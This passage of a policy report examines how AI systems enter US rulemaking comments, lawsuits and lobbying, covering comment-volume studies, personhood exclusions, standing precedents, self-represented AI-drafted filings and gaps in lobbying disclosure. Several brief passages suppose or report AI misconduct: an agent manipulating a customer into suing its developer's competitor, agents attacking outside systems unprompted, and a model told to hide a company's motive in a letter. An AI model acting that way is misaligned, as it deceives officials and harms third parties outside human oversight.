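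The total number of comments isn't much of a guide either. Marcum and Paine found that Regulations.gov published about 46,000 comments a year on rules from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The increase came mostly from a few contested proposals that drew enormous responses. *Computationally Assisted Regulatory Participation* (Livermore, Eidelman and Grom, 2018) described agencies as deluged years before ChatGPT. Until September 2026, anyone could also inflate the number of comments that the site displayed as received. Marcum and Haddad raised one proposal's count from 310 to more than a million by typing a large figure into a box that asked how many people their comment represented, as they report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026). Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed overhaul of federal grants that had actually received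 about 164,000.

### What AI-written comments contain

Spangher and colleagues also gave five language models the proposals from 558 rulemakings and compared the models' comments with the ones people had sent. Between 65 and 82% of the models' arguing techniques and writing habits had a match among the human comments, but only 18 to 30% of their claims did. People concentrated on the few provisions that worried them, while the models commented on nearly the whole proposal. The models opposed something outright in about 5% of their claims, compared with 30% for people, and they hardly ever argued from experience. Most of the models agreed with government and industry commenters more often than with labour unions, and telling them to write as a union made little difference.

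The results probably understate what AI can do now. The newest model tested, GPT-5, is more than a year old and ran at a low reasoning setting. The only research tool any model had was a search through facts from other comments. A union lawyer who gave a current AI agent the members' injury records and asked it to attack one section would very likely get something closer to a specialist's work.

Many users will supply much less than that. Federal Regulation Digest's *Comment Helper* offers to turn a description of someone's concern into a "substantive" comment. A warehouse worker who types in one sentence and files whatever comes back could end up asking for a modest amendment to a rule they wanted to stop. If thousands of people did this, the record would shift towards moderate, procedural objections without anyone intending it.

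### The overload argument

In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues worry that AI could overwhelm agencies with comments. Writing a comment used to take enough time to keep submissions within what staff could read. AI removes that effort for senders, but staff still have limited hours. Each group does best by sending more comments, which slows the process for everyone. Agencies then protect themselves with complicated forms, paid priority handling, or rules that let them ignore whole classes of submissions, and these measures first shut out people with little time or money. This can happen without anyone lying, and a well-behaved AI system adds as much to the volume as a malicious one.

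The usual reply is that agencies weigh the content of comments and don't count them as votes. Software can group identical comments, and increasingly paraphrases of them, so the agency answers each argument once. This reply seems right for campaigns like those of 2017.

It works much less well against ten thousand comments that each make a different technical point, because the agency has a duty to respond to their content. In Spangher and colleagues' test, more than half of the models' claims were on a topic that human commenters had raised but made a point that no human had made. This counts as a failure in the test, which measured how well the models represent people, but it would give agency staff more points to check, some of them possibly good. A rule has only so many real flaws, and the agency can dismiss a weak objection in a sentence. But somebody first has to work out that it is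 weak, look up the studies it cites and make sure they exist. If the agency misses the one serious objection among thousands, it could lose the rule.

Delay helps whoever prefers the current law, which can be industry or its opponents, because repealing a rule normally takes the same procedure as making one. A gas company could use AI to hold up a clean air rule, and an environmental group could use it to slow down a deregulatory administration. Agencies can also use AI to sort the comments they receive, and at least seven federal agencies report using it to help analyse them. Critics such as Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, object to any use of AI in making rules.

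The number of comments can also matter politically, even where it has no legal weight. In E&E News' *Inside the oil industry’s efforts to sway regulatory comment periods*, Jane Patton of the Center for International Environmental Law argues that comments prompted by an oil industry group gave the EPA political cover for a decision on carbon storage in Louisiana. Officials who already favor a decision may find 20,000 supportive letters very useful, whoever wrote them.

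So the reply addresses only the crude version of the worry. The more sophisticated version is still mostly a forecast. The problem in California was who had sent the comments, and the agency there had enough time to read them.

### Advice to agencies

ACUS's 2021 recommendation, which supplied the definitions of computer-generated and falsely attributed comments, suggests that agencies use software to find duplicates and post one example with a count instead of every copy. Under the recommendation, people should be able to have comments falsely submitted in their names anonymised or taken down. An agency that relies on a comment it knows to be falsely attributed should keep an anonymised copy in the public file.

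ACUS has since reopened the subject. In April 2026 it advertised for a consultant on processing comments, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026), and in October it asked for public comment on the subject.

The Brennan Center would go further. Among other things, it proposes that governments:

- verify that a human being is submitting each comment, without excluding people with disabilities or collecting more data than necessary
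- hold more public hearings and town halls
- survey people whom the government already knows a policy affects, such as those who receive a benefit
- change the law so that agencies may disregard submissions shown to come fraudulently from bots.

The surveys look like the best of these. An agency that wants to know what the public thinks will learn more from a survey of the people affected than from a comment file, which records only the views of people who chose to write or were recruited by a paid campaign. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues favour randomly selected citizen panels for a similar reason, since nobody can flood a panel by volunteering. Neither surveys nor panels help with technical comments, where the agency needs to know whether a claim is true, not how many people share it. Screening comments with software is risky too. The Brennan Center thinks only a highly accurate tool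 would satisfy the Act, and OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because it wasn't accurate enough.

### What a personhood exclusion would remove

If Congress copied Tennessee and declared that "person" in the Administrative Procedure Act does not include AI, an AI agent that filed a comment in its own name would not be an interested person. The agency could probably leave the comment unanswered, but ignoring a good point would still be risky. Courts also overturn rules when an agency has overlooked an important aspect of the problem, and any company could repeat the point in its own comment. The agent could also file anonymously if it got past the reCAPTCHA test on Regulations.gov, which works the same whether or not the agent is a legal person.

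The exclusion wouldn't stop an AI system from writing an organization's comments or deciding which rules to comment on. Companies have always signed comments that hired lawyers and economists wrote, and agencies have never needed to know who the author was. A trade association could have an AI agent read every notice in the *Federal Register*, choose which proposals to oppose and draft the objections, with a manager approving each one in a few seconds. Each comment would come from a legal person with an obvious interest in the rule, so the agency would owe it the same response as the shop owner's.

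The exclusion would have more effect in court, because an AI system that isn't a legal person can't sue over the final rule. But a company that the rule injures can sue, and courts will generally let it rely on an objection that someone else put in the record.

A rule about authorship would affect more comments than any definition of "person". The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, would require agencies to verify as far as possible that a human being submitted each online comment. The shop owner would pass that check, but her three pages would count as a computer-generated comment, which the bill defines much as ACUS does. Every agency would have to adopt a policy on the "posting and consideration" of such comments. The bill has a separate clause protecting the consideration of mass comments, but no equivalent for computer-generated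 ones. An agency might therefore decide to give her comment less weight, though a court could well find that this conflicts with the duty to consider relevant points.

A House committee approved the bill in July 2026, with 24 Republicans voting for it and 19 Democrats against, according to Legis1. The bill also orders a report within two years on how common computer-generated comments are and how to identify them. Agencies would have to adopt their policies after one year, before the report is due.

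## Lawsuits and court filings

Agencies answer good comments largely because somebody might take them to court. Courts are much stricter than agencies about who may take part, and an AI system has no realistic way to take part in a case under its own name. A person who sues with an AI system's help doesn't face that obstacle, and many more people now sue without a lawyer than did before ChatGPT.

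### What a lawsuit can change

A judge can suspend a rule, as the Supreme Court did with the EPA's smog plan, or strike it down. A judge can also order an agency to do something it has unlawfully refused or delayed. In 2007 Massachusetts and its allies won a Supreme Court ruling that the EPA had given no good reason for declining to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Court held that these gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and lower courts then had to follow that reading in cases between other parties. Because defending even a weak lawsuit costs money, some defendants settle, sometimes by changing the policy the plaintiff disliked.

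Advocacy groups sue for all of these reasons. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents that attacked outside computer systems with no human directing them. If the groups win the injunction they want, a judge will have regulated AI developers without a legislative vote.

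### Getting a case heard

A plaintiff in federal court has to pass four gates:

1. Capacity to sue. Rule 17(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure mostly sends the judge to state law: the home state's for a human being, the chartering state's for a company, and the law of the state where the court sits for nearly everything else.
2. Standing. The plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably remedy.
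3. A cause of action, meaning a law that lets this kind of plaintiff sue over this kind of wrong.
4. Somebody to file the case. Human beings may represent themselves, but a company or an association needs a lawyer, and a non-lawyer can't appear for anyone else.

State personhood exclusions can affect federal cases by determining whether a party has the legal capacity to sue. If an AI system sued in a federal court in Salt Lake City, it would fall into the residual category of parties whose capacity depends on the law of the state where the court sits. The judge would therefore apply Utah law, which forbids recognising an AI system as a legal person. In a state with no exclusion, the judge would still have to find a law that gives software the capacity to sue, and would almost certainly find none.

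Courts also dismiss many people's lawsuits for lack of standing. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, a policy lawyer in Hawaii sued to protect the state's residents from increasingly powerful AI, arguing that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake. In 2025 the federal judge rejected that argument, found the feared harms too speculative, and dismissed the case, but allowed him to amend most of his claims.

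*GPT, Esquire* describes a March 2025 case in which a man representing himself before a New York appeals court played a video of an AI-generated avatar beginning his argument. The judges stopped the video at once and scolded him for not telling them beforehand.

### Whales and a monkey

The best precedents on nonhuman plaintiffs concern animals. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a self-appointed lawyer for the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins sued the President over a Navy sonar. The lawyer said the sonar injured the animals and sought to force environmental reviews before the Navy used it in wartime. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, saw nothing in Article III of the Constitution that limits lawsuits to human beings. The judges reasoned that Congress could authorise a suit in an animal's name, just as the law allows suits in the names of companies,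 ships and infants.

But Congress had not authorized animals to sue. The Endangered Species Act and the Administrative Procedure Act let a "person" sue, and their definitions of the word list individuals, companies and associations but no animals. As a fallback, the lawyer argued that the whales formed an association. That argument failed because an association's members must be able to sue in their own right, and the whales couldn't. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a group of people, had already won a permanent injunction restricting peacetime use of the same sonar in waters rich in marine life.

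The Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) to Naruto, a crested macaque that had allegedly taken photographs of himself with an unattended camera. The animal rights group PETA sued the camera's owner for copyright infringement as the monkey's "next friend", someone who sues for a party unable to do so. The judges held that Naruto had standing under the Constitution but no claim under the Copyright Act, because animals can sue under a statute only if it plainly says so, and the Act does not. They added that the Act gives rights to an author's widow, widower and children, terms that describe human families.

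After an unpromising hearing, PETA settled with the photographer, who agreed to give a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities protecting macaques, and asked the court to drop the appeal. The judges refused, ordered PETA to pay the photographer's legal fees for the appeal, and wrote that it seemed to use Naruto as "an unwitting pawn in its ideological goals". A court would have the same reason to distrust anyone who claimed to speak for an AI system.

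*Can AI Sue in Federal Court?* applies these precedents to AI. It argues that the Constitution would allow AI systems to sue if a statute authorized it, and it urges Congress to pass one for superintelligent AI, partly to improve humanity's chances of survival. The constitutional argument seems too quick. The whales could point to damaged tissue, while an AI system would have to show that something had injured it and not merely its owner. The judges in Naruto's case also thought the whale decision was wrong, and followed it only because it was binding precedent.

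The wording of some statutes might give an AI system a slightly stronger claim to sue than a whale has. The Endangered Species Act's definition of "person" ends with "any other entity subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The judges found it obvious that the Act protects animals and does not let them sue, but that reasoning would not rule out software. They would probably still want Congress to say plainly that an AI system can sue. New Zealand's parliament was that explicit about the Whanganui River in 2017, and the river is now a legal person with human guardians who act in its name.

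### Thaler's machines

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, has spent years trying to have AI systems recognised as inventors and authors. He sued in his own name, so his legal capacity to sue was not at issue, and he lost on the wording of the statutes. In August 2022 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ruled that an inventor must be human because the Patent Act calls inventors "individuals", according to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries* (2022). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

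Thaler's copyright claim was for a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. In 2025 an appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register it, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court turned down his appeal without comment, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Thaler had argued that he owned the picture as an employer owns what an employee makes. According to *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens, that argument failed because there has to be a valid copyright before anyone can own it. He had also given up the simplest argument, that he was the author, by naming the machine as the author on the form.

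The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case sets no precedent, so Knobbe Martens overstates its effect by treating it as in effect extending the human-author rule to the whole country. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) points out that the Court could still take up the question in a later case.

No federal law denies AI systems personhood, so the judges in all of these cases based their decisions on ordinary statutes. A personhood exclusion would not have changed the outcomes, but it could prevent future judges from ruling differently. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest calls personhood "a flexible and political concept" and expects judges to have to decide whether to extend it to AI. The prediction deserves some weight because Forrest is a former federal judge.

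Legislators also had courts in mind. Tammy Nichols, who pushed for Idaho's law, told Kalantry that personhood could give machines "the same standing as humans or corporations in courts and contracts" (*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, 2025). Idaho's statute stops an Idaho judge from granting machines that standing, but challenges to federal rules usually rest on acts of Congress, which the statute can't change.

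### Suits in an AI system's name

In March 2026, Seth Brunell asked a Vermont court for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from updating its software. Presenting himself as their guardian, he claimed that he had found four entities in the software, named Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, and that the update would destroy them. The judge denied his request the same day.

The Vermont Superior Court's order in *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026) lists what Brunell would have had to establish first: that the four were autonomous beings, that they had rights strong enough to override OpenAI's control of its own software, and that they were able to appoint him. The judge didn't need to settle any of these questions, because Brunell had no standing to raise somebody else's rights and wasn't a lawyer. His own loss was apparently some income, which money could repair later, so there was no emergency.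 The judge planned a fuller hearing once Brunell had formally served OpenAI with the papers. The judge reached this decision without relying on a personhood exclusion, which Vermont doesn't have.

A second example is barely a lawsuit at all. In early 2026 the betting site Polymarket took wagers on when an AI agent from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, would first sue a human being. What looked like such a suit soon appeared. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026) dismissed it as a stunt, since an agent is neither a person nor a company. (Anyone who had bet on an early date also had a reason to file one.)

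### One rule, three plaintiffs

Suppose the agency issues its final rule on work schedules without addressing the hardware shop owner's payroll records. Her AI agent notices the omission and drafts a complaint asking a federal court to strike down the rule. Three plaintiffs could file this exact complaint.

| Gate | The AI agent | The shop owner | An association of shop owners who use the agent |
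|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Stops. No law gives software the capacity to sue | Passes | Passes, even if it never incorporates |
| Standing | Very likely stops. The rule costs the agent nothing | Passes. She has to pay for compliance | Passes if a member could sue and the case fits the group's purpose |
| Cause of action | Stops. The agent isn't a "person" under the Administrative Procedure Act | Passes | Passes |
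| Somebody to file | Stops, unless a lawyer volunteers as one did for the whales | Passes, with or without a lawyer | Passes if it hires a lawyer |

The association needs real shop owners as members. If its members were the AI agents, it would fail as the whales' association did. Software enthusiasts with no shops or employees would, like the lawyer in Hawaii, have no injury. But one member with a payroll is usually enough, and the agent could find that member, suggest founding the association and choose the court. A company harmed by the rule would also have standing, even if an AI agent managed it.

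If the shop owner wins, the judge can set the rule aside, usually for every employer in the country. The agent gets the same result as if it had been the plaintiff, as long as someone with a legal injury is willing to sue.

### People who sue without a lawyer

For two decades, about 11% of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners involved someone without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that this share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. There were 41,490 such cases that year, compared with an annual average of 23,210 before 2023, and almost all the growth came from plaintiffs. Self-representation rose most in cases that mainly require a clear written account of what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes, and hardly changed in patent and securities cases. An AI detector flagged 1% of sampled complaints from 2023 and 18%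 of those from early 2026.

This evidence doesn't prove that AI caused the surge. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, suggests that consumer debt and defaults may have driven people into court, as hard times seem to have done before. Self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. But the recent rise is several times larger, and debt doesn't explain why so many of the complaints read as if a chatbot wrote them.

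*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) tries to isolate the change by comparing these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the prisoners, or 5.7 after allowing for earlier trends. Zhang, Esposito and Yang work for a company that produces AI benchmarks, but the court figures don't depend on its products. The comparison helps rule out a general change in how courts handle cases. It is less useful for testing Tashea's explanation, because foreclosures wouldn't affect prisoners' petitions. AI very likely accounts for a good part of the surge, but nobody has shown how much.

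Self-represented plaintiffs who appear to use AI are not winning more often. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) flagged complaints whose style suggested AI drafting. These complaints cited more law than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. The difference may be due more to weak cases than to the drafting, since a chatbot will help with a claim that a lawyer would have advised against. The number of cases brought with lawyers has barely changed, which suggests that many of the self-represented plaintiffs would not have sued without AI.

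Losing cases still take up a court's time. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first six months than before the chatbots. TechSpot describes one such litigant, a Minnesota man named Sauve, who came back after an earlier dismissal with a neatly typed complaint and 50 additional filings. Staff had to read and enter every one before the judge dismissed the case again and ordered any further filings shredded. But MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Judge Braswell doesn't see the spread of AI-written filings as necessarily a concern.

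Few of these lawsuits would change public policy even if they succeeded, because most are ordinary disputes with an employer, a lender or a local official. They are more likely to have an effect by raising legal costs. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a count by an employers' law firm that found self-represented employment suits rose by 49% in 2025. If that continues, companies may change how they dismiss people or lobby for higher barriers to suing, even if no plaintiff intended it.

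Challenges to federal rules still mostly need lawyers, and AI systems aren't yet reliable enough to replace them. In an October 2026 test that Zhang and colleagues cite, the best model fully completed only about a quarter of a set of demanding legal tasks. But a trade association that already has lawyers could use a less reliable system to compare every new rule with the comments on it, pick out the points the agency failed to answer, and draft a complaint for the lawyers to fix.

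### Briefs and money

Groups that are not parties to a case and have no injury of their own can also try to influence it by filing a friend-of-the-court brief, which tells the judges how the group thinks they should rule. Two conservative groups filed one in Thaler's copyright case, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), and told the Supreme Court that its "continued silence" was no longer helpful. The Court declined the case without comment.

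Judges do not have to respond to an amicus brief, which makes it a weaker tool than a comment on a proposed rule. However, it is cheap to produce, and AI lowers the cost further. The Supreme Court requires a lawyer to file the brief and to disclose whether a party's lawyer helped write it and which outsiders helped pay for it. These requirements cover the people behind a brief reasonably well, but a group would not have to disclose that its AI system chose the case and wrote every word.

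People can pay for someone else's lawsuit without having been injured themselves, because courts require only the plaintiff to show an injury. The investor Peter Thiel secretly financed the wrestler Hulk Hogan's privacy suit against Gawker, a news site that had angered Thiel years earlier. Hogan won $140 million in 2016, and Gawker went bankrupt. An AI system that advised a wealthy donor on which lawsuits to support could have considerable influence over the law without being named in the court file.

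### What the signer risks

Courts have a protection against careless and abusive filings that agencies mostly lack. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer or self-represented party who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will, that its legal arguments aren't frivolous, and that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment. A judge who finds otherwise can fine the signer or make them pay the other side's costs. Someone who knowingly lies to an agency in a comment might be prosecuted, but an agency can't fine a commenter for failing to check a citation.

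Judges do penalize people for citing invented cases. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute removed a California lawyer from the case over fictitious citations in three filings and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs. An appeals court in Missouri imposed a $10,000 penalty on a self-represented man for the same kind of mistake. The shop owner read only the first page of her comment before she signed it. If she did that with a complaint and the second page cited an invented case, a court could order her to pay a penalty or costs.

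The threat of sanctions works better on lawyers, who have licences to lose and will meet the same judges again, than on people with no money. Mealey's *Judge: Pro Se Plaintiff May Not Use AI In Drafting Amended Complaint* (2025) describes an Arizona man who had permission to sue without paying the usual fees and filed a complaint that appeared to be written by ChatGPT, with plenty of legal authority but no facts. A fine would have achieved little, so the judge told him to write the amended complaint himself, without AI. Cohen-Sasson also found that complaints flagged as AI-written came disproportionately from first-time plaintiffs, who may never have heard of Rule 11.

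Some judges have gone further. One federal judge in northern Ohio issued a *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI* that bans lawyers and self-represented parties in the judge's cases from using AI to prepare any filing. Violations can lead to fines or dismissal. The order exempts Google searches, but Google now often shows an AI-written summary above the results, so it is already hard to tell which uses are banned. Such a ban is also hard to enforce, and it does the most harm to people who can't afford a lawyer and would have used the software honestly. It seems better to hold whoever signs a filing responsible for its errors, because a judge can look up a citation much more easily than find out who wrote it.

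Sanctions apply to filings that are false, frivolous or malicious. As AI systems get better at checking their own citations, fewer of their filings will fall into these categories. The certificate covers the purpose of a filing but not who thought of it. Suppose an AI agent tried to cripple a competitor of its developer by persuading one of the competitor's customers, who had a genuine grievance, to sue. The customer could sign an accurate complaint in good faith, and the judge would have no reason to ask who suggested the lawsuit.

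## Lobbying and letters to legislators

Unlike a judge, who has to rule on a lawsuit, a member of Congress can ignore a letter or act on it without saying why. People who want something from legislators must therefore persuade them or be useful to them. AI systems can already do much of that work, but American lobbying law reveals little of it because Congress wrote the law to track people who are paid to talk to officials.

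### What lobbyists supply

Much of a lobbyist's work is supplying information. A senator's aide who handles labour, health and transport can't know what a bill would cost a chain of hardware shops, but the chain's lobbyist can tell her by the afternoon. Lobbyists also draft amendments, questions for hearings, and talking points for members who agree to help. They know when to act, which matters because a change that is easy while a subcommittee is writing a bill may be impossible a week later. They also know the people involved, so their calls get answered.

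AI systems can already supply the information and drafting for lobbying, and they can help with some of the timing. Committee calendars, past votes and lists of co-sponsors are public, so an AI agent can follow them in Congress and all fifty state legislatures at once. But if a committee chair has privately decided to drop a section of a bill, people who know the chair's staff personally will usually hear about it first.

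Lobbying relationships still depend on personal trust. An aide who repeats a lobbyist's false figure in public will stop taking that lobbyist's calls, so lobbyists with careers to protect have a reason to be accurate. An AI agent writing from a new email address has no such reputation to lose. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives the example of a former chief of staff who phones the member of Congress she used to work for and asks only about the status of a bill. The question would be routine from most callers, but the guidance presumes that her client expects the call to be part of an effort to influence the member.

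Officials may come to trust an AI system they use every day, which would give that system influence but would not help one that emails them from outside.

### Who has to register in Washington

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 doesn't restrict who may lobby. It makes paid lobbyists, or the organisations that employ them, register with Congress and file public reports every quarter. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress*, a lobbyist is an "individual" who meets three conditions:

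- A client or employer pays for the individual's services.
- Those services include more than one lobbying contact.
- Lobbying activities take up at least 20% of the time that the individual spends working for that client over three months.

In the Lobbying Disclosure Act, "individual" almost certainly means a human being, which is how the Federal Circuit interpreted the same word in the Patent Act. The lobbying law's list of "persons or entities" includes corporations, labour unions and state governments, but not software.

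A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic message to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about a bill, a rule, a federal programme or contract, or a nomination that the Senate must confirm. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President, all staff in the President's executive office, senior political appointees, and generals and admirals. Most career civil servants fall outside the definition, even those who write the rules. "Lobbying activities" include lobbying contacts and any research, planning or drafting done for use in them.

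The definition of a contact has nineteen exceptions. One covers written comments in a public proceeding, so companies' comments to agencies on proposed rules don't count, presumably because anyone can already read them. Others cover testimony to a congressional committee and written answers to an official's request for specific information. Work on an exempt message can still count towards the 20% if it supports a contact. For example, an employee who drafts a public comment and then uses it to brief a senator's office would have to include the drafting time.

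A lobbying firm also needn't register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists needn't register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter. These thresholds date from January 2025 and will next be adjusted in January 2029, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements*.

### Two phone calls

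Suppose a hardware chain with thirty small shops opposes a bill in Congress on workers' schedules. Its AI system compares the bill with the firm's payroll, works out which subcommittee members are undecided, drafts an amendment that exempts shops with fewer than five employees, and writes talking points for each office. The firm's finance director reads all this and phones aides to two of the members. This takes ten of the roughly 500 hours she works that quarter.

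Dunmore pays her, and she has made two lobbying contacts. But she spent only 2% of her time on lobbying, so she isn't a lobbyist. If nobody else at the firm is a lobbyist either, Dunmore has nothing to register, however much it paid for the AI system.

Suppose Dunmore has no AI system and does the research and drafting herself. It takes 150 hours, or 30% of her quarter. If her salary and overheads cost the firm $60,000 a quarter, it has spent $18,000 on lobbying, which is over the threshold. The firm must register within 45 days, and its reports must give her name, the bill, what the firm wanted to discuss about it, and which chambers of Congress she contacted. She makes the same two phone calls in both cases, but the firm does not have to register when an AI system does the preparation, because the 20% test measures human time.

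Firms could split the work this way before AI. The House guidance describes a law firm where one lawyer makes the contacts but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, while a colleague spends 25% and makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist, and the firm doesn't have to register. A small company can now do the same with a software subscription instead of a second lawyer.

If Dunmore already had a registered lobbyist, the AI system would appear in its reports only as an expense. The guidance treats human helpers the same way. When a research assistant prepares talking points for a chief executive's meeting, the employer includes the cost in its total but doesn't name the assistant. Registrants report a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, so a company that spent $41,000 on people and $900 on AI would report $40,000.

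The law fits even less well if the AI system sends the messages itself. Suppose it emails all 535 members of Congress on Dunmore's behalf. Each email looks like a lobbying contact, since the definition covers electronic messages and doesn't specify who must send them. But no individual made the contacts, so there is no lobbyist. A prosecutor could argue that whoever started the system made the contacts, but that person would still have to meet the 20% threshold. A company that sells fully automated lobbying could also avoid registering, even if it charged $100,000 a quarter, because a "lobbying firm" must have an employee who is a lobbyist and the Act defines employees as individuals.

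The aides who open those emails may not learn who paid for them. The finance director has to name her client if an aide asks on the phone, but written messages require disclosure only when a foreign entity is behind them.

### The same firm in Brussels

The European Union's rules cover more of the AI system's work. The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021) defines an "interest representative" as any natural or legal person, or any group or network, that tries to influence EU policy. The activities covered include contacting officials, preparing amendments and position papers, commissioning research, organising grassroots campaigns and answering public consultations. Dunmore would be an interest representative as soon as it had either software or a person draft the amendment.

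The Transparency Register also has no 20% test. Its *Guidelines* tell organisations to register even if only one person does this work and spends a tenth of their time or less on it.

But registration is voluntary until an organisation wants to do something that requires it. The Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025) calls this the conditionality principle. Dunmore would have to register before it met a European Commissioner or a member of the Commissioner's private office, or spoke at a public hearing of a parliamentary committee. It could probably phone two parliamentary assistants without registering.

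| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Must Dunmore register? | No, because nobody reaches 20% | Only for meetings and other access that depend on registration |
| How does the AI system's drafting count? | Only through the hours that people spend on it | As a covered activity in itself |
| If Dunmore is on the register, whom does it name? | Employees who are lobbyists | The person legally responsible and the person in charge of EU relations |
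| Where does the cost of the AI system appear? | In a total rounded to the nearest $10,000 | In a range, such as €10,000 to €24,999 |
| Does Dunmore report the AI system's share of the work? | No | No |

The European approach seems better suited to AI because it depends on what an organisation is trying to do, not on how many hours its staff work. But the form would make Dunmore look smaller than it is. Dunmore has to count everyone involved in influencing policy, including interns and volunteers, and convert their time into full-time jobs. The finance director would count as a tenth of a job, and the AI system that did most of the work wouldn't count at all.

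Registrants also promise that any unregistered third party they outsource tasks to will meet equivalent ethical standards. This promise could cover an AI supplier, though Dunmore could probably do little to ensure that the supplier meets those standards beyond reading its terms of service.

### An early AI lobbyist

The idea of an AI lobbyist is nearly as old as ChatGPT. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) gave two OpenAI models the title, subjects and official summary of a bill in Congress, and a company's description of its own business. The models were asked to judge whether the bill might be relevant to the company, explain their answer and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. If a model judged the bill relevant, it wrote a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes.

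Nay tested the models on 485 pairs of bills and companies with known answers. The bill was irrelevant to the company in 70.9% of the pairs, so always answering "no" would have scored 70.9%. The older model, text-davinci-002, scored only 52.2%. The newer one, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in late November 2022, scored 75.1%, or about 20 more correct answers than always answering "no". On the 433 pairs where its stated confidence was above 90, it scored 79%.

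The model was worse at writing letters, and needed a person to tell it to favour the company and hide the company's motive. Nay's example used Alkermes, a drug maker, and a bill that would have let Medicare, the government health insurance programme for older people, negotiate drug prices. The model first wrote a letter that warmly supported the bill and suggested extra incentives for drug companies to negotiate. Nay then told the model that the company wanted higher profits and less regulation, but that the letter should give "broader reasons" for its requests. The second letter asked the government to take research and marketing costs into account when it negotiated, which is much closer to what a drug company's lobbyist would write.

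Nay never tested whether such a letter would persuade anyone, and the scores are now out of date. Nay gave the models short summaries because they couldn't process long bills. A current AI agent can read the whole bill, the laws it amends and the company's internal files, and most users wouldn't have to tell it that a drug company benefits from high drug prices.

### Machine-written letters to state legislators

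In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether officials take machine-written letters seriously, using GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these letters and had it write new ones. They then used a program to send 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. Kreps and Kriner compared how often the legislators replied to each kind, reasoning that a busy office won't answer a message that is obviously from a machine.

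Overall, legislators replied to the GPT-3 emails about two percentage points less often than to human-written ones. Reply rates were nearly identical on guns and health. The GPT-3 emails got fewer replies on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by around four points at most. They got slightly more on education, but Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* omits that this difference was not statistically significant. Some of the emails contained telltale mistakes. In one, a single father introduced himself as Rebecca Johnson, and a puzzled politician wrote back to ask whether Rebecca was really his name.

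The experiment shows that staff couldn't reliably spot machine-written letters even in 2020, when the machine made mistakes like that one. It is much weaker evidence of influence. A reply may be a standard letter that changes nobody's vote, and Susan Lerner of Common Cause New York, a group that campaigns for open government, told Gothamist that the use of email was one of the study's limitations. The study also didn't compare the machine's letters with letters from real constituents. The students presumably lived outside most of the districts they wrote to.

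Companies now sell similar services, including CiviClick, whose platform sent the emails to the Los Angeles air board in 2025. A company that paid for such a campaign aimed at Congress could leave most of the cost out of its lobbying reports. The Lobbying Disclosure Act doesn't cover grassroots lobbying, the practice of getting members of the public to contact their representatives. In an example from the House guidance, a corporation that wants a new road reports what it spent on its lobbying plan, but not what it paid for advertisements urging citizens to write in.

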